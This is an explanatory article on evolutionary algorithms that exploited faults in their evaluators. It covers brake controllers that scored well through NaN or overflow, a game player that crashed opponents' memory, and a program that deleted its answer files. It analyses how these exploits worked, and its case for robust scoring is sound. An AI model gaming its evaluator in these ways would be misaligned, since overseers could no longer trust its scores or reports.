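# Evolved programs that won by numerical overflow, division errors and crashes in the scoring program

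## How evolutionary search scores candidates and how scoring arithmetic fails

Evolutionary search looks for a good design, program or strategy by varying a population of candidates, scoring each one, and building the next population from the high scorers. Engineers use it when they can score a solution but do not know how to write one. In 1997 Robert Feldt used it to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. He got near-perfect scores from controllers that applied forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed to zero. In the same year, a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

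Lehman, Clune and colleagues tell both stories in their 2020 article, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which gathers 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The researchers behind each anecdote supplied the account and signed as co-authors, so the testimony is first-hand, though these two accounts describe events from about twenty years earlier. Because the organizers chose the stories for being striking, the collection is good evidence that such things happen but can't show how often.

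### Variation, evaluation and selection

Evolution needs copying, variation and some difference in success between the variants, and a computer program can provide all three. It can copy a data structure, change parts of the copy at random, and select which copies to keep. To guide the selection, the researcher writes a fitness function, which turns a candidate's behaviour into a number called its fitness. Lehman and colleagues suggest scoring a legged robot by how far it walks before falling over. In some systems a lower number is better. The evaluator is the program that runs the candidate and returns this number, and it includes whatever the scoring depends on, such as a physics simulator, an opponent or a folder of test files.

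In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, often formulas stored as trees. To vary them, the system cuts a branch from one tree and inserts it into another, or replaces a branch with a random one. Any branch can land anywhere, so the search will eventually produce a formula that divides by zero or multiplies two enormous numbers. Many designers therefore replace ordinary division with a "protected" version that returns a default value, typically 1, when the divisor is zero. Overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for its number format, is harder to guard against because many programming languages don't report it.

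Selection then decides who reproduces. In tournament selection the computer draws a few candidates at random and the best of them becomes a parent. The number drawn sets the strength of selection: in a tournament of two, a mediocre candidate has a fair chance, and in a tournament of thirty it has almost none. Fitness-proportional selection works more like a lottery in which each candidate holds tickets according to its score. Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, give the rule as

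$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that selection picks candidate $i$, $f_i$ is its fitness and $N$ is the size of the population. Four candidates with fitness 1, 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent.

If a fault in the evaluator turns the 4 into 4,000,000, that candidate's chance of selection under the proportional rule rises from 40 per cent to more than 99.999 per cent. Its chance under tournament selection stays the same, because it was already the best of the four and a tournament depends only on which score is highest, not on the margin. Boldi and colleagues note that proportional selection can impose less pressure than tournament selection, but one hugely inflated score in the population reverses that comparison.

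Neither method uses anything about a candidate except its fitness. If the number is wrong, no later step in the loop corrects it.

### What computers do with numbers that do not fit

A computer usually stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, most often 32 or 64. Thirty-two bits allow 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, different patterns, and a result that needs more bits loses some. In Java, multiplication keeps the low-order bits of the true product and drops the rest, according to Oracle's *Chapter 15. Expressions*, the part of the language specification that defines the arithmetic operators. For example, 65,536 × 65,536 is 2^32, which in binary is a 1 followed by 32 zeros. The lowest 32 bits are all zeros, so the computer stores 0. Programmers call this wraparound because a number that passes the top of the range continues from the bottom, like the odometer of an old car.

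A number that overflows can also wrap around to a value other than zero. Java's ordinary integers run from about −2.1 billion to 2.1 billion, so 50,000 × 50,000 comes out as −1,794,967,296. Negation can overflow too. The range holds one more negative value than positive ones, so negating the most negative number returns the same number, and a simulator that computes the size of a force this way can get a negative size. Java raises no error in these cases, though it does when a program divides an integer by zero.

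The result of an overflow depends on the language and the type of number. C guarantees wraparound for unsigned integers (those that cannot be negative) but not for signed ones. GNU's *13.2.1 Basics of Integer Overflow* describes C programs that assume signed integers wrap around anyway and can misbehave once the compiler optimizes them. Other software replaces an oversized result with the largest value the format can hold. A candidate that owes its score to wraparound may therefore score quite differently under another compiler.

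Physics simulators mostly use floating-point numbers, which consist of some digits and an exponent. They can represent much larger values than integers of the same size, up to about 1.8 × 10^308 in the common 64-bit format. Nearly all current hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard for these numbers. Under this standard, an oversized result becomes a special value, infinity, instead of wrapping around. Dividing a nonzero number by zero also gives infinity. Operations with no sensible answer give NaN, short for "not a number". These include zero divided by zero, infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity, and infinity times zero.

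NaN spreads. Any sum, product or quotient with a NaN in it is again NaN, so one undefined step early in a simulation can carry through to the final fitness. NaN also has no place in the order of numbers. As Oracle sets out, following IEEE 754, every test with "less than" or "greater than" is false if either side is NaN, and floating-point division never halts a Java program, so nothing draws attention to what has happened. A programmer who wants to punish excessive force might write these four lines of Java:

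```
double force = 0.0 / 0.0;              // NaN
double penalty = 0.0;
if (force > 5000.0) penalty = 100.0;   // NaN > 5000.0 is false
double fitness = 100.0 - penalty;      // 100.0, full marks
```

In a real evaluator, the first line would be a long calculation that happened to end in NaN. The comparison on the third line is false, so the computer skips the penalty and the candidate keeps full marks. If the code had instead granted full marks only when the force was *at most* 5,000, the same NaN would have failed the test, even though the two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers. CERT, which publishes secure-coding rules for Java, warns that validation checks written without NaN in mind can give unexpected results.

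Selection code can have the same weakness. A simple tournament starts with the first candidate as the winner and replaces it whenever a later candidate has a greater fitness. If the first candidate's fitness is NaN, no later candidate can pass that test, and the NaN wins. If the NaN comes later in the draw, it loses. Proportional selection fails if any fitness is NaN or infinite. A single NaN makes the total NaN, so every candidate's share is also NaN. If one candidate has infinite fitness, its share is infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and every other candidate's share drops to zero.

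### Four routes from a failure to a good score

An arithmetic fault does little harm to a search if the candidate that triggers it scores badly, because selection discards that candidate. The cases in which the fault improves the candidate's score fall into four groups.

Many evaluators subtract points for things the designer does not want, such as stress, error, delay or fuel use. If one of these quantities grows until it overflows and wraps to zero or a negative number, or becomes a NaN that the penalty doesn't catch, the candidate with the most of it is scored as if it had the least. This happened with the aircraft brake.

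Ratio scores can also fail, because they grow without limit as the denominator shrinks towards zero. A designer who wants an efficient walker may score distance divided by energy, and one who wants accuracy may score one divided by the error. A candidate whose energy use the simulator fails to count can then beat every candidate that really walks. Boldi and colleagues convert an error $e$ into a fitness of $1/(1+e)$, so an error of 0.01 gives 0.990 and an error of zero gives the maximum of 1. With $1/e$, the same two errors would give 100 and infinity. The extra 1 in the denominator limits the score but does not protect against a false error. A candidate with a wrongly computed error of zero still gets the maximum score, and an error total that had wrapped round to −1 would make the denominator zero.

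When candidates compete, the opponent's software is part of the evaluator, so the match rules have to cover what happens when that software stops working. In the Austin tournament, a player that crashed forfeited the game. That rule was reasonable for a programming class, but it also meant that an evolved player could win by making its opponent exceed its memory limit.

The last kind of failure occurs in the scoring program itself. A missing file, a time-out or a crash leaves the evaluator without a result, so someone has to decide how the code should handle that case. An evaluator fails open if it ignores a missing, invalid or crashed result or treats it as a success. Lehman and colleagues report an evolved program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Ignoring a failure can also raise a candidate's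 score, though it may look more innocent. Suppose a candidate scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on four tests, for an average of 0.55. If it instead crashes on the two tests it does worst at, and the evaluator averages only the remaining scores, its average rises to 0.85. Counting each crash as zero would lower the average to 0.425.

A denominator that approaches zero gives an unbounded score, as does an overflow to infinity that counts in the candidate's favour. The other failures give the best score the scale allows: no stress on the aircraft, a win in every game, or every test passed. Researchers can easily see that a fitness of 10^300 is wrong, but they are less likely to question a perfect score, because they were hoping for one and an excellent candidate could in principle earn it.

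### Proxy, goal and extremal divergence

Feldt wanted aircraft that stopped quickly and without damage, but the search received a number that a simulator computed from forces. The goal is what the designer wants the score to stand for, and the proxy is the score as the evaluator measures it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats measured objectives in general as "at best, a proxy" for the true objective.

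Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal among the candidates they have seen or can imagine, but strong selection takes a search beyond those candidates. Extremal divergence occurs when the relation between proxy and goal that held for ordinary candidates fails at extreme scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, covers this effect under Goodhart's law and distinguishes it from measurement error. Measurement error makes the top scorers somewhat worse than their scores suggest, and a statistician can allow for that. An extremal failure is harder to foresee because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

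A team at the University of Freiburg evolved programs to play the Atari game Q\*bert at a time when the best score for such programs was around 24,000. One program found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without the game advancing to the second. The platforms blinked, the points kept coming, and the total reached nearly a million, according to Lehman and colleagues. Points normally measured how well a program played, but this total came from a bug in the game.

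Integer overflow shows the break at a single step. Suppose an evaluator squares a force and stores the result in an unsigned 32-bit integer, with lower scores better. (This is an illustration, not Feldt's code.)

| Force | True square | Stored score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60,000 | 3,600,000,000 | 3,600,000,000 |
| 65,535 | 4,294,836,225 | 4,294,836,225 |
| 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |
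| 65,537 | 4,295,098,369 | 131,073 |

The score ranks whole-number forces correctly up to 65,535. A force of 65,536 is worse than all of these but gets the best possible score. A researcher could test the evaluator on thousands of sensible forces without finding the error.

A search that moved only in small steps would have trouble reaching that point, because the candidates just short of it have the worst scores. Getting there takes a jump, such as a large mutation or a starting population that includes absurd values. Selection can shrink a denominator gradually over many generations, however, because each reduction raises the score a little.

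A candidate can also score well without achieving the goal even when the evaluator works correctly. When Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures in a simulated world, he scored their average ground speed over ten seconds and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Their speed was real, but it was a poor measure of walking. Here, an exploit means a candidate that scores well through a fault in the evaluator and does not do the task, so Sims's creatures are not exploits. Lehman and colleagues make a similar distinction between misspecified fitness functions and bugs that evolution exposes, but they class the deleted answer files as misspecification. That classification is debatable, because a test that awards full marks when its answer file is missing has a bug, just as a force calculation that rolls over to zero does.

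## The aircraft brake controller that overflowed a force calculation

Feldt's brake controllers exploited a fault in the evaluator, but published descriptions of that fault differ. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, wrote in 2020 that a force too large to store rolled over to zero. In his 2002 doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt had written that the programs returned NaN. An overflow and a NaN need different fixes, and the design of the experiment provides some evidence for which account is correct.

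### The braking task

An arresting system stops an aircraft with a cable that lies across its path. The aircraft's hook catches the cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a program to control the brakes. Every 10 metres, the program had to read how much cable had run out and how fast the drum was turning, then set the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. It had to handle aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, with at most 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. A 25,000 kg aircraft reaches that limit at about 84 metres per second.

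The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres and as close as possible to a target distance, which Feldt put at 275 metres in a later report on the same system. The force in the cable or tape could not exceed 360 kilonewtons. The pilot could not undergo more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity (2.8 g), and the force on the hook had to stay below a structural limit that varied with the aircraft's mass and speed. Stopping from 100 metres per second in 275 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 1.9 g, which is below the pilot's limit. But the program was not given the aircraft's mass, so it had to start braking before it could distinguish a light aircraft from a heavy one.

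Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier and mention heavy bombers landing. Feldt's papers from the 1990s describe a runway, and his requirements came from a US Air Force specification for a portable arresting system. The upper limit of 25,000 kg is also far below the weight of a modern heavy bomber. The runway is probably correct, and the carrier looks like a detail that changed in the retelling. The discrepancy doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason for some caution about the other details in the later account.

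The experiment used a Java version of a simulator written in C for other research in Feldt's department. It moved the aircraft forward in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, or about 6 metres at top speed. After each landing the evaluator assigned penalties for overrunning the tape and for excessive cable force, deceleration and hook force. The penalty for an overrun was 80 per cent of the maximum, plus up to 20 per cent more for aircraft still moving fast at the 335-metre mark, so selection could favour a program that had nearly stopped the aircraft over one that had not braked at all.

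The evaluator calculated a program's fitness by adding up its penalties over all the test landings, so a perfect program scored zero. Any program that avoided triggering the penalties also scored zero, whether or not it stopped the aircraft.

### Near-perfect scores almost at once

Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for the heaviest aircraft. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. Some controllers produced enormous forces that the simulator treated as zero, so the evaluator recorded no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

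This explanation is incomplete. An aircraft with no force acting on it does not slow down, so it should have run past the 335-metre mark and incurred the overrun penalty. The false zero must have affected the stress readings but not the motion, or something else must have led the simulator to count the aircraft as stopped, for the exploit to earn a near-perfect total. Lehman and colleagues do not say which of these happened.

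Feldt gave his earlier account in a technical report of November 2002, which forms part of the thesis. He wrote that the simulator did not correctly handle exceptional conditions coming from the controllers. A program that returned NaN in one specific state of the simulation could reach the goal "without expending any energy", and soon every program in the population did so. The software gave no warning. Feldt looked for a fault only because the results were too good for such a hard task, and he spotted it easily when he traced one simulated landing step by step.

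### How a NaN or an overflow could cancel the penalties

Neither account includes the faulty code, so the reconstruction below is an inference from Feldt's description of the system and from how Java handles numbers.

The evolved programs calculated with floating-point numbers, so an oversized force would have become infinity, exceeded every limit and incurred the full penalty. For a force to literally roll over to zero, the simulator must have stored it as an integer at some point. That is possible, but Feldt describes no such step. The overflow would also have had to happen in a later integer calculation, because Java caps an oversized value at the largest integer during conversion.

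A NaN is much easier to produce. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, a workshop paper Feldt published in 1999, lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as functions that every program could use. For any input $v$, the formula $(v-v)/(v-v)$ is zero divided by zero, which gives NaN. Random tree-building can easily put such a branch in the first generation. A formula that divides the length of cable by itself would give NaN only when the length is zero, at the moment the hook catches, and 1 everywhere else. This would fit Feldt's remark about a specific state of the simulation.

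Feldt lists the division function as "Div" and does not say whether it was protected against a zero divisor. Even if it was, the programs could still produce NaN in other ways. Half the parameter settings in the published experiments also allowed the exponential function, which overflows to infinity in 64-bit arithmetic once its input passes about 709. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN.

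The following Java fragment is an illustration, not Feldt's code. It shows how a NaN brake pressure could produce a perfect landing:

```
while (velocity > 0.0) {
    double force = pressure * area;              // NaN
    if (force > peakForce) peakForce = force;    // false, peak stays at 0
    velocity -= force / mass * 0.0625;           // NaN
    position += velocity * 0.0625;               // NaN
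}                                                // NaN > 0.0 is false: loop ends
if (position > 335.0)     penalty += 800.0;      // false, no penalty
if (peakForce > 360000.0) penalty += 800.0;      // false, no penalty
```

The loop should run until the aircraft stops, but a NaN velocity ends it after one step, and the rest of the code treats the aircraft as stationary. Neither penalty test fires, so the program passes without the brakes having done any work. This would supply the missing step in the overflow explanation, because the same NaN that hides the force also ends the simulated landing.

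In half the settings of the published experiments, Feldt added a small penalty that grew with the distance between the stopping point and the target. In the fragment above, this penalty would have become NaN and made the total fitness NaN instead of zero. Whether the program was selected would then have depended on how the selection code compared NaN with ordinary scores.

The two accounts may also describe different parts of one chain of events. When the hook first catches, the cable runs straight across the runway, so none of its tension pulls the aircraft backwards. A simulator that includes this geometry multiplies the tension by zero at that instant. If the tension has already overflowed to infinity, the result is NaN. If the simulator then converts the NaN to a whole number, Java makes it 0, so an enormous force would have become zero.

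| Possible mechanism | Effect on the score | Agrees with Feldt (2002) | Agrees with Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number force wraps round to zero | No force penalties | No | Yes |
| Floating-point force becomes infinity | Full force penalties | No | No |
| Program returns NaN | Penalty tests may not fire | Yes | No |
| Infinite force becomes NaN in a later step | Penalty tests may not fire | Partly | Partly |
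| Java converts a NaN force to a whole number | Force of zero, no force penalties | Yes | Partly |

The 2002 account is better evidence of the mechanism than the 2020 version. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event, for readers interested in software faults, and it fits the floating-point programs in his published papers. The 2020 version appeared more than two decades after the event, in a collection for a wider audience. Both support the central fact that controllers got near-perfect scores from a numerical fault without doing the task, but it is less certain that the fault was an overflow.

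A programmer could guard against enormous forces by adding a line that replaces any pressure above the maximum with the maximum. That would stop a finite overflow or an infinity at the controller's output, but a NaN would pass through and needs a separate test.

### The experiment after the repair

Feldt corrected the fault, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. The thesis says this is the experiment reported in his 1998 and 1999 papers, so their results come from the repaired simulator.

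The 1998 experiment consisted of 80 runs, five for each of 16 combinations of parameters. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations. With 25 test landings per program, a run included about five million simulated landings, and all 80 runs together took five days. Feldt then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings spread evenly over the permitted masses and speeds. A landing counted as a success only if the program met all the limits.

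The programs succeeded on 87.01 per cent of the landings on average. The best succeeded on 96.08 per cent, with 392 failures, and the worst on 63.91 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with the near-perfect scores in the first attempt, which came from the penalties during evolution rather than the later test. But they show no sign of an immediate solution, and Feldt concluded in the thesis that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

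The failures after the repair also make physical sense. With light, fast aircraft, the programs tended to exceed the deceleration limit, probably because they did not account properly for mass. With heavy, fast aircraft, they often overloaded the hook or failed to stop in time. At least one of the 80 programs succeeded on each landing, but on 22 landings only one did. A real controller should do worse on some landings than others, since the energy it has to absorb varies so much. A program that returned NaN at the moment of contact could get the same perfect result whatever the aircraft weighed, so a score that does not fall as the task gets harder is one sign of an exploit.

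Feldt evolved brake controllers mainly to find out whether genetic programming could supply the different versions needed for N-version programming, in which several programs do the same job and a vote decides the output. Voting helps only if the programs make different mistakes. To encourage differences, Feldt varied eight parameters, including the available functions, the use of subroutines and the mutation rate. He then formed all 120 groups of three from the ten best programs. In 41 of the groups, the vote failed less often than the best single member, and the largest improvement reduced failures from 559 to 444.

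Voting cannot correct a mistake that every version has learned from the same evaluator. Feldt warned in the 1998 paper that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure" for all the programs. He compared it to the specification in ordinary N-version programming, where an error in the specification can lead separate teams to write the same mistake into their code. Feldt does not mention the NaN episode in this warning, but it is an example of the problem. Once the whole population relied on the exploit, a vote among three of its members would have given no protection.

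The 1999 paper draws on 400 controllers, 25 for each of the 16 parameter settings. Feldt used their failures to question the requirements. Some programs kept deceleration low but had more overruns, and others did the reverse, so he suggested that a customer might have to decide which limit mattered more. None of the 400 exceeded the 360-kilonewton cable limit, and he proposed that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might be enough.

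That last inference is reasonable only if the cable check works, because a check disabled by a NaN would also report no violations. Feldt's review of the repaired simulator makes such a fault less likely, but a limit that no candidate ever breaks is worth testing directly, by giving the evaluator a force known to exceed it.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

Neither the 1998 nor the 1999 paper mentions the fault in its description of the simulator. Feldt published the story in 2002 to argue that if evolution could find a fault in a simulator nobody had meant to test, it might find faults in software generally. He noted that other researchers had similar experiences but seldom reported them in papers, and he quoted Peter Bentley, an evolutionary computation researcher at University College London: "The bugs are never reported in any publication". Bentley and Feldt later co-authored the 2020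 collection, in which Lehman and colleagues call such discoveries "unintended debugging".

However, a search for high scores exposes a fault only if the fault helps a candidate program. If the simulator had treated a NaN as a crash and given the worst possible score, selection would have removed the programs that triggered it, and Feldt might never have noticed. A researcher who wants to look for bugs on purpose has to change what the search rewards.

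One way is to reward inputs for reaching untested parts of a program. Suppose a section of code runs only when an aircraft weighs exactly 4,000 kg. Random tests will rarely hit that value, but a search can score each test by how close it comes. An input of 4,010 kg scores better than one of 9,000 kg, so selection moves the population towards inputs that run the section. Another way is to reward inputs that bring a program close to breaking its specification. Feldt's thesis describes work by Nigel Tracey and colleagues, who searched for inputs that the specification allowed but that produced results it forbade. They also applied search to a real safety-critical system and found inputs that caused exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program's normal execution.

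Feldt designed a more open-ended tool called WISE, short for Workbench for Interactive Software Engineering, and built a prototype in the programming language Ruby. It assembles tests from small pieces of code, such as one that creates a list, one that chooses its length and one that calls the function under test. Twelve evaluators reward a test for showing something new. The initial weight is 10 for breaking a stated condition, 9 for a previously unseen exception and 1 for an unusual input value. WISE shows the most novel tests to the developer, who decides whether each reveals a bug, a gap in the specification or correct behaviour. These decisions adjust the weights and guide the search.

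This leaves the final judgement to a person, as in the brake experiment, where Feldt had to work out what the software's strange result meant. But the search in WISE is meant to produce strange results, so the developer does not have to become suspicious first.

The thesis gives only modest evidence that the prototype works. In its one case study, Feldt wrote a function to find the largest element in a list and deliberately made it skip the last element. The tool first found that the function failed on an empty list. It then produced a list containing −196,424,314 and 837,355,386, for which the function returned the smaller number. Feldt did not compare the tool with random testing, which would have done well on this bug because the last of two random numbers is the larger about half the time.

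The studies Feldt reviews give a clearer comparison. Pargas, Harrold and Peck tested six small programs with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. It did no better than random testing on the smallest, but it did better on the three largest. Michael and McGraw compared several search methods on larger and more complex programs, including a 2,046-line part of an autopilot system, on which a genetic algorithm performed best. Random testing did worst as complexity increased. Evolutionary search seems most useful for finding faults that a tester is unlikely to hit by chance.

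Lehman and colleagues credit the brake experiment with leading to ideas about evolution in software testing and requirements. Other researchers later recognized the papers on these ideas as important early work in search-based software engineering, which treats problems such as choosing tests or planning a design as searches for a high score. Feldt's experiment was an early contribution to that field, but evolutionary testing had already begun. Jones, Sthamer and Eyres published a method for generating tests with a genetic algorithm in 1996, a year before Feldt evolved the brake controllers.

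## The tic-tac-toe player that made opponents run out of memory

Feldt's brake controllers scored well because a simulator mishandled a number. In the five-in-a-row tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, the other competitors' software failed instead.

The tournament was the final project of a graduate AI course that Risto Miikkulainen taught in 1997. Students could use any technique, and according to Lehman and colleagues most submitted conventional search programs, which look ahead through possible moves and replies. The entry that crashed its opponents used an evolved neural network. It made its distant move at the start of the game, and the other programs ran out of memory enlarging their stored boards to include the stone.

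Miikkulainen also told the story in an interview with David Beyer for the technical publisher O'Reilly. In that version, the opening move was "millions of spaces away" and the evolved player won the competition, whereas the 2020 article mentions only "a lot of wins". The board is a very large grid in the interview and infinitely large in the article. Miikkulainen co-wrote the article, so the two versions are not independent. Neither names the student who built the player, and the student appears not to have published an account.

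### How the network chose a move

The entry used SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method from Miikkulainen's research group that evolves three-layer neural networks. The input units represent the board. Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by connection weights, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output units combine these numbers, again using weights, to produce a move.

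Many systems evolve whole networks, but SANE evolves two populations, one of single hidden neurons and one of "blueprints", lists of neurons that together form a network. The program builds a network from each blueprint, has it play, and gives the blueprint the resulting score. Each neuron gets the average score of the networks it belonged to. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen used 4,000 neurons and 200 blueprints for a nine-by-nine board. Each network had 500 neurons, so a neuron took part in an average of 25 networks per generation. Within a few hundred generations, the search produced networks that beat a simple Go program, although the researchers had built in no knowledge of the game.

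Those networks had one output unit for each point on the board, and a higher value meant a better move, so they could not choose a point off the board. An earlier Othello system, described in Moriarty and Miikkulainen's *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks* (1995), was stricter. It gave each network 64 outputs, one per square, and considered only the outputs for legal moves.

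An unlimited board would need infinitely many outputs of this type. The student therefore encoded the position of the move in units with an exponential activation function, which could cover a wide range of coordinates. Neither account gives the formula. The simplest version would be

$$x = e^{s}, \qquad s = \sum_j w_j h_j$$

where $x$ is the distance along one axis, $h_j$ is the value of hidden neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of its connection to the output unit. (Negative coordinates would need some further device.) If $s$ is 7, the move lands 1,097 squares away. Doubling every weight raises $s$ to 14 and the distance to about 1.2 million. With an ordinary linear output, the same change would have moved the stone from square 7 to square 14.

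### The cost of storing one distant stone

There is also no record of how the opponents stored the board, except that they expanded it to include the new move. An opponent could, for example, have used a square array with one byte per cell, stretching from the origin to the farthest stone. It could also have used a list of occupied squares, which needs about nine bytes per stone, with four for each coordinate and one for the player.

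| Distance of the move along both axes | Size of the array | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121 bytes | 9 bytes |
| 1,000 | 1 million bytes | 9 bytes |
| 8,000 | 64 million bytes | 9 bytes |
| 65,535 | 4.3 billion bytes | 9 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion (10^12) bytes | 9 bytes |

A program with 32-bit addresses can refer to at most 4.3 billion bytes, so the fourth move would exhaust its address space no matter how much memory the computer had. On a machine with 64 megabytes, 8,000 squares would be enough. A real list carries some overhead, but its size does not depend on how far apart the stones are.

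The attack works much better when the stone is far away along both axes. If the opponent stored the board as a rectangular array that just enclosed the stones, a move a million squares to the right and 20 squares up would need only about 21 million bytes.

The choice of origin also matters. *Homework 1* (2000), from a later class at UT Austin, set a game of connect-four on an infinite grid and specified that the first piece fixes the origin. A distant opening move therefore does no harm, because it becomes the centre of the board, and an attacker needs a second piece to create the distance. Connect-four also limits the damage because pieces drop to the bottom of their column, so a piece a million columns away makes the grid very wide but leaves it only a few rows high. Nothing in the assignment connects these choices to the events of 1997.

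### Whether evolution selected the move

A network could have found the distant opening by chance. In the Go system, an empty board sets every input to zero, so every hidden neuron outputs 0.5. Suppose 100 such neurons feed each of two exponential outputs through random weights with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum $s$ then has a standard deviation of 5, and a distance of 8,000 squares requires an $s$ of about 9. Roughly one random network in 800 would open that far away along both axes. If the search tried 200 networks per generation, as the Go experiments did, such a network would probably appear within the first several generations. These sizes come from the Go work, so the estimate shows only that an ordinary search could easily have found the move.

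Selection could favour the move only if it won games during training, so at least some of the training opponents must have crashed, and the training program must have counted those crashes as wins. Neither account identifies these opponents, which may have been classmates' entries or the student's own search program. If the training opponents could handle distant stones, selection would not have favoured the move, and its appearance in the tournament would have been an accident of the encoding.

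Lehman and colleagues' wording supports selection as the explanation. They write that evolution discovered the move led to wins and that the reason "turned out to be" the crashes, which suggests that the wins came before the explanation. The network also probably didn't evolve during the tournament, at least if the 1997 rules resembled later ones. Miikkulainen and the teaching assistant, Mayberry (2000), told the 2000 class by email that the tournament could not support programs that were still training.

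The evolved player also had to handle the board after its own distant move without running out of memory. It received a description of the board as input, so its software must have stored distant stones compactly or given the network only part of the board.

### Where the fault lay

The opponents' programs had a bug. The assignment called for an unlimited board, but they ran out of memory when a legal move was very far from the existing stones. Their programmers could easily have missed this, because search programs normally consider squares near the existing stones, so two of them could play each other many times without needing a large array.

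Miikkulainen and Mayberry asked the 2000 class to check their opponents' moves because "a few programs from previous classes" had made invalid moves and false claims of victory. Such a check would not have helped here, because every empty square on an unlimited board is legal, however distant. But Lehman and colleagues call the far-off moves "nonexistent", which makes more sense if the grid was very large but had an edge. If the move was beyond that edge, the referee program should have rejected it, and much of the fault would lie in that program.

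Under the forfeit rule, the evolved player won when the bug in its opponents' programs made them crash. A class at RPI, a technical university in New York State, handled crashes differently in a Connect 4 tournament with 46 entries and 2,070 games. Many of the students' players had bugs, so the organizer changed the tournament program to make a random valid move for any player whose code produced an error. This would have helped the Austin opponents only a little. The distant stone would still be on the board at the next turn, so the same program would probably fail again and play at random for the rest of the game. Running out of memory can also shut down a program before any error handling takes effect. A random move also can't be chosen fairly on an unlimited board, because it is impossible to give infinitely many squares an equal chance.

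A limit on distance would have worked better. If every stone had to be within ten squares of an existing one, then after 100 moves no stone could be more than 1,000 squares from the first along either axis. Even a wasteful program could hold the whole game in an array of about four million bytes. The limit would hardly affect normal play, because a stone far from all the others takes several turns to become useful. The student could have added a similar limit to the network by having it rank a list of nearby squares. Miikkulainen and Mayberry told the 2000 class by email that evolved networks are usually better at ranking alternatives than at producing accurate absolute values.

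Although the bug was in the opponents' code, the organizer was best placed to prevent the crashes, because one rule would have protected every entry.

### Whether the player won fairly

If the board was unlimited and a crash meant a forfeit, the player broke no rule. The other students had the same chance to write a more robust player. In the interview with Beyer, Miikkulainen called its opening "a very creative way of winning."

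Exploiting an opponent's weakness is also normal in games. In the Othello experiments, Moriarty and Miikkulainen left mobility out of the opposing search program's strategy to give the networks a weakness to exploit. Mobility means restricting the opponent's choice of moves until only bad ones remain. After 2,000 generations, the best networks won 70 per cent of their games against the program by playing for mobility.

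But mobility is a sound strategy against many opponents, including strong human players, whereas a stone a million squares away helps only against software that cannot store it and wastes a turn against anyone else. The player's wins were therefore legitimate under the tournament rules but poor evidence that it could play five-in-a-row. The distant opening was an exploit if the goal was to evolve a good player of the game, which seems closer to the purpose of an AI course.

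A ban on exploits would have to be broad to cover this case. Montana State University's *Program 4*, an assignment for a tournament of Gomoku (five-in-a-row), told students not to take advantage of flaws in the referee program, but the Austin player took advantage of flaws in its opponents. An instruction to students also does not affect an evolutionary search unless someone builds it into the fitness function.

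Neither account mentions testing the network against an opponent that stored the board as a list, though a few such games would have shown how well it could play. They also leave out the number of entries and games, the player's win rate, and how many of its wins came from crashes.

### A contest in which crashing the opponent is the aim

In CodeGuru Xtreme, an annual programming contest for high-school students, the aim is to make rival programs fail. The contest grew out of Core War, a programming game from 1984. Each entry, called a survivor, is a program of at most 512 bytes in the machine-level language of the 8086 processor. The game engine loads the survivors at random positions in 64 kilobytes of shared memory and runs them in turn, one command at a time. A survivor loses if it attempts an illegal command or uses memory outside its permitted area. Survivors attack by overwriting each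 other's code so that a rival's next command is illegal. The last one running gets a point, and if several are still running after 200,000 rounds, they share it.

Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment*, evolved programs for the CodeGuru competition, called survivors, from random code by playing them against winning human-written entries from earlier years. Although the search had no access to the opponents' source code, it produced programs that exploited weaknesses in the survivors they trained against. Causing a crash is the skill that CodeGuru's score is supposed to measure, unlike in the Austin tournament, where a crash was a poor sign of skill at the game.

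All survivors in the contest share a memory of fixed size, so one cannot win by making its rival's memory grow. The engine also disqualifies any program that reaches outside the shared memory. Crashing the engine itself would be a failure of the evaluator and would not count as a success under either set of rules.

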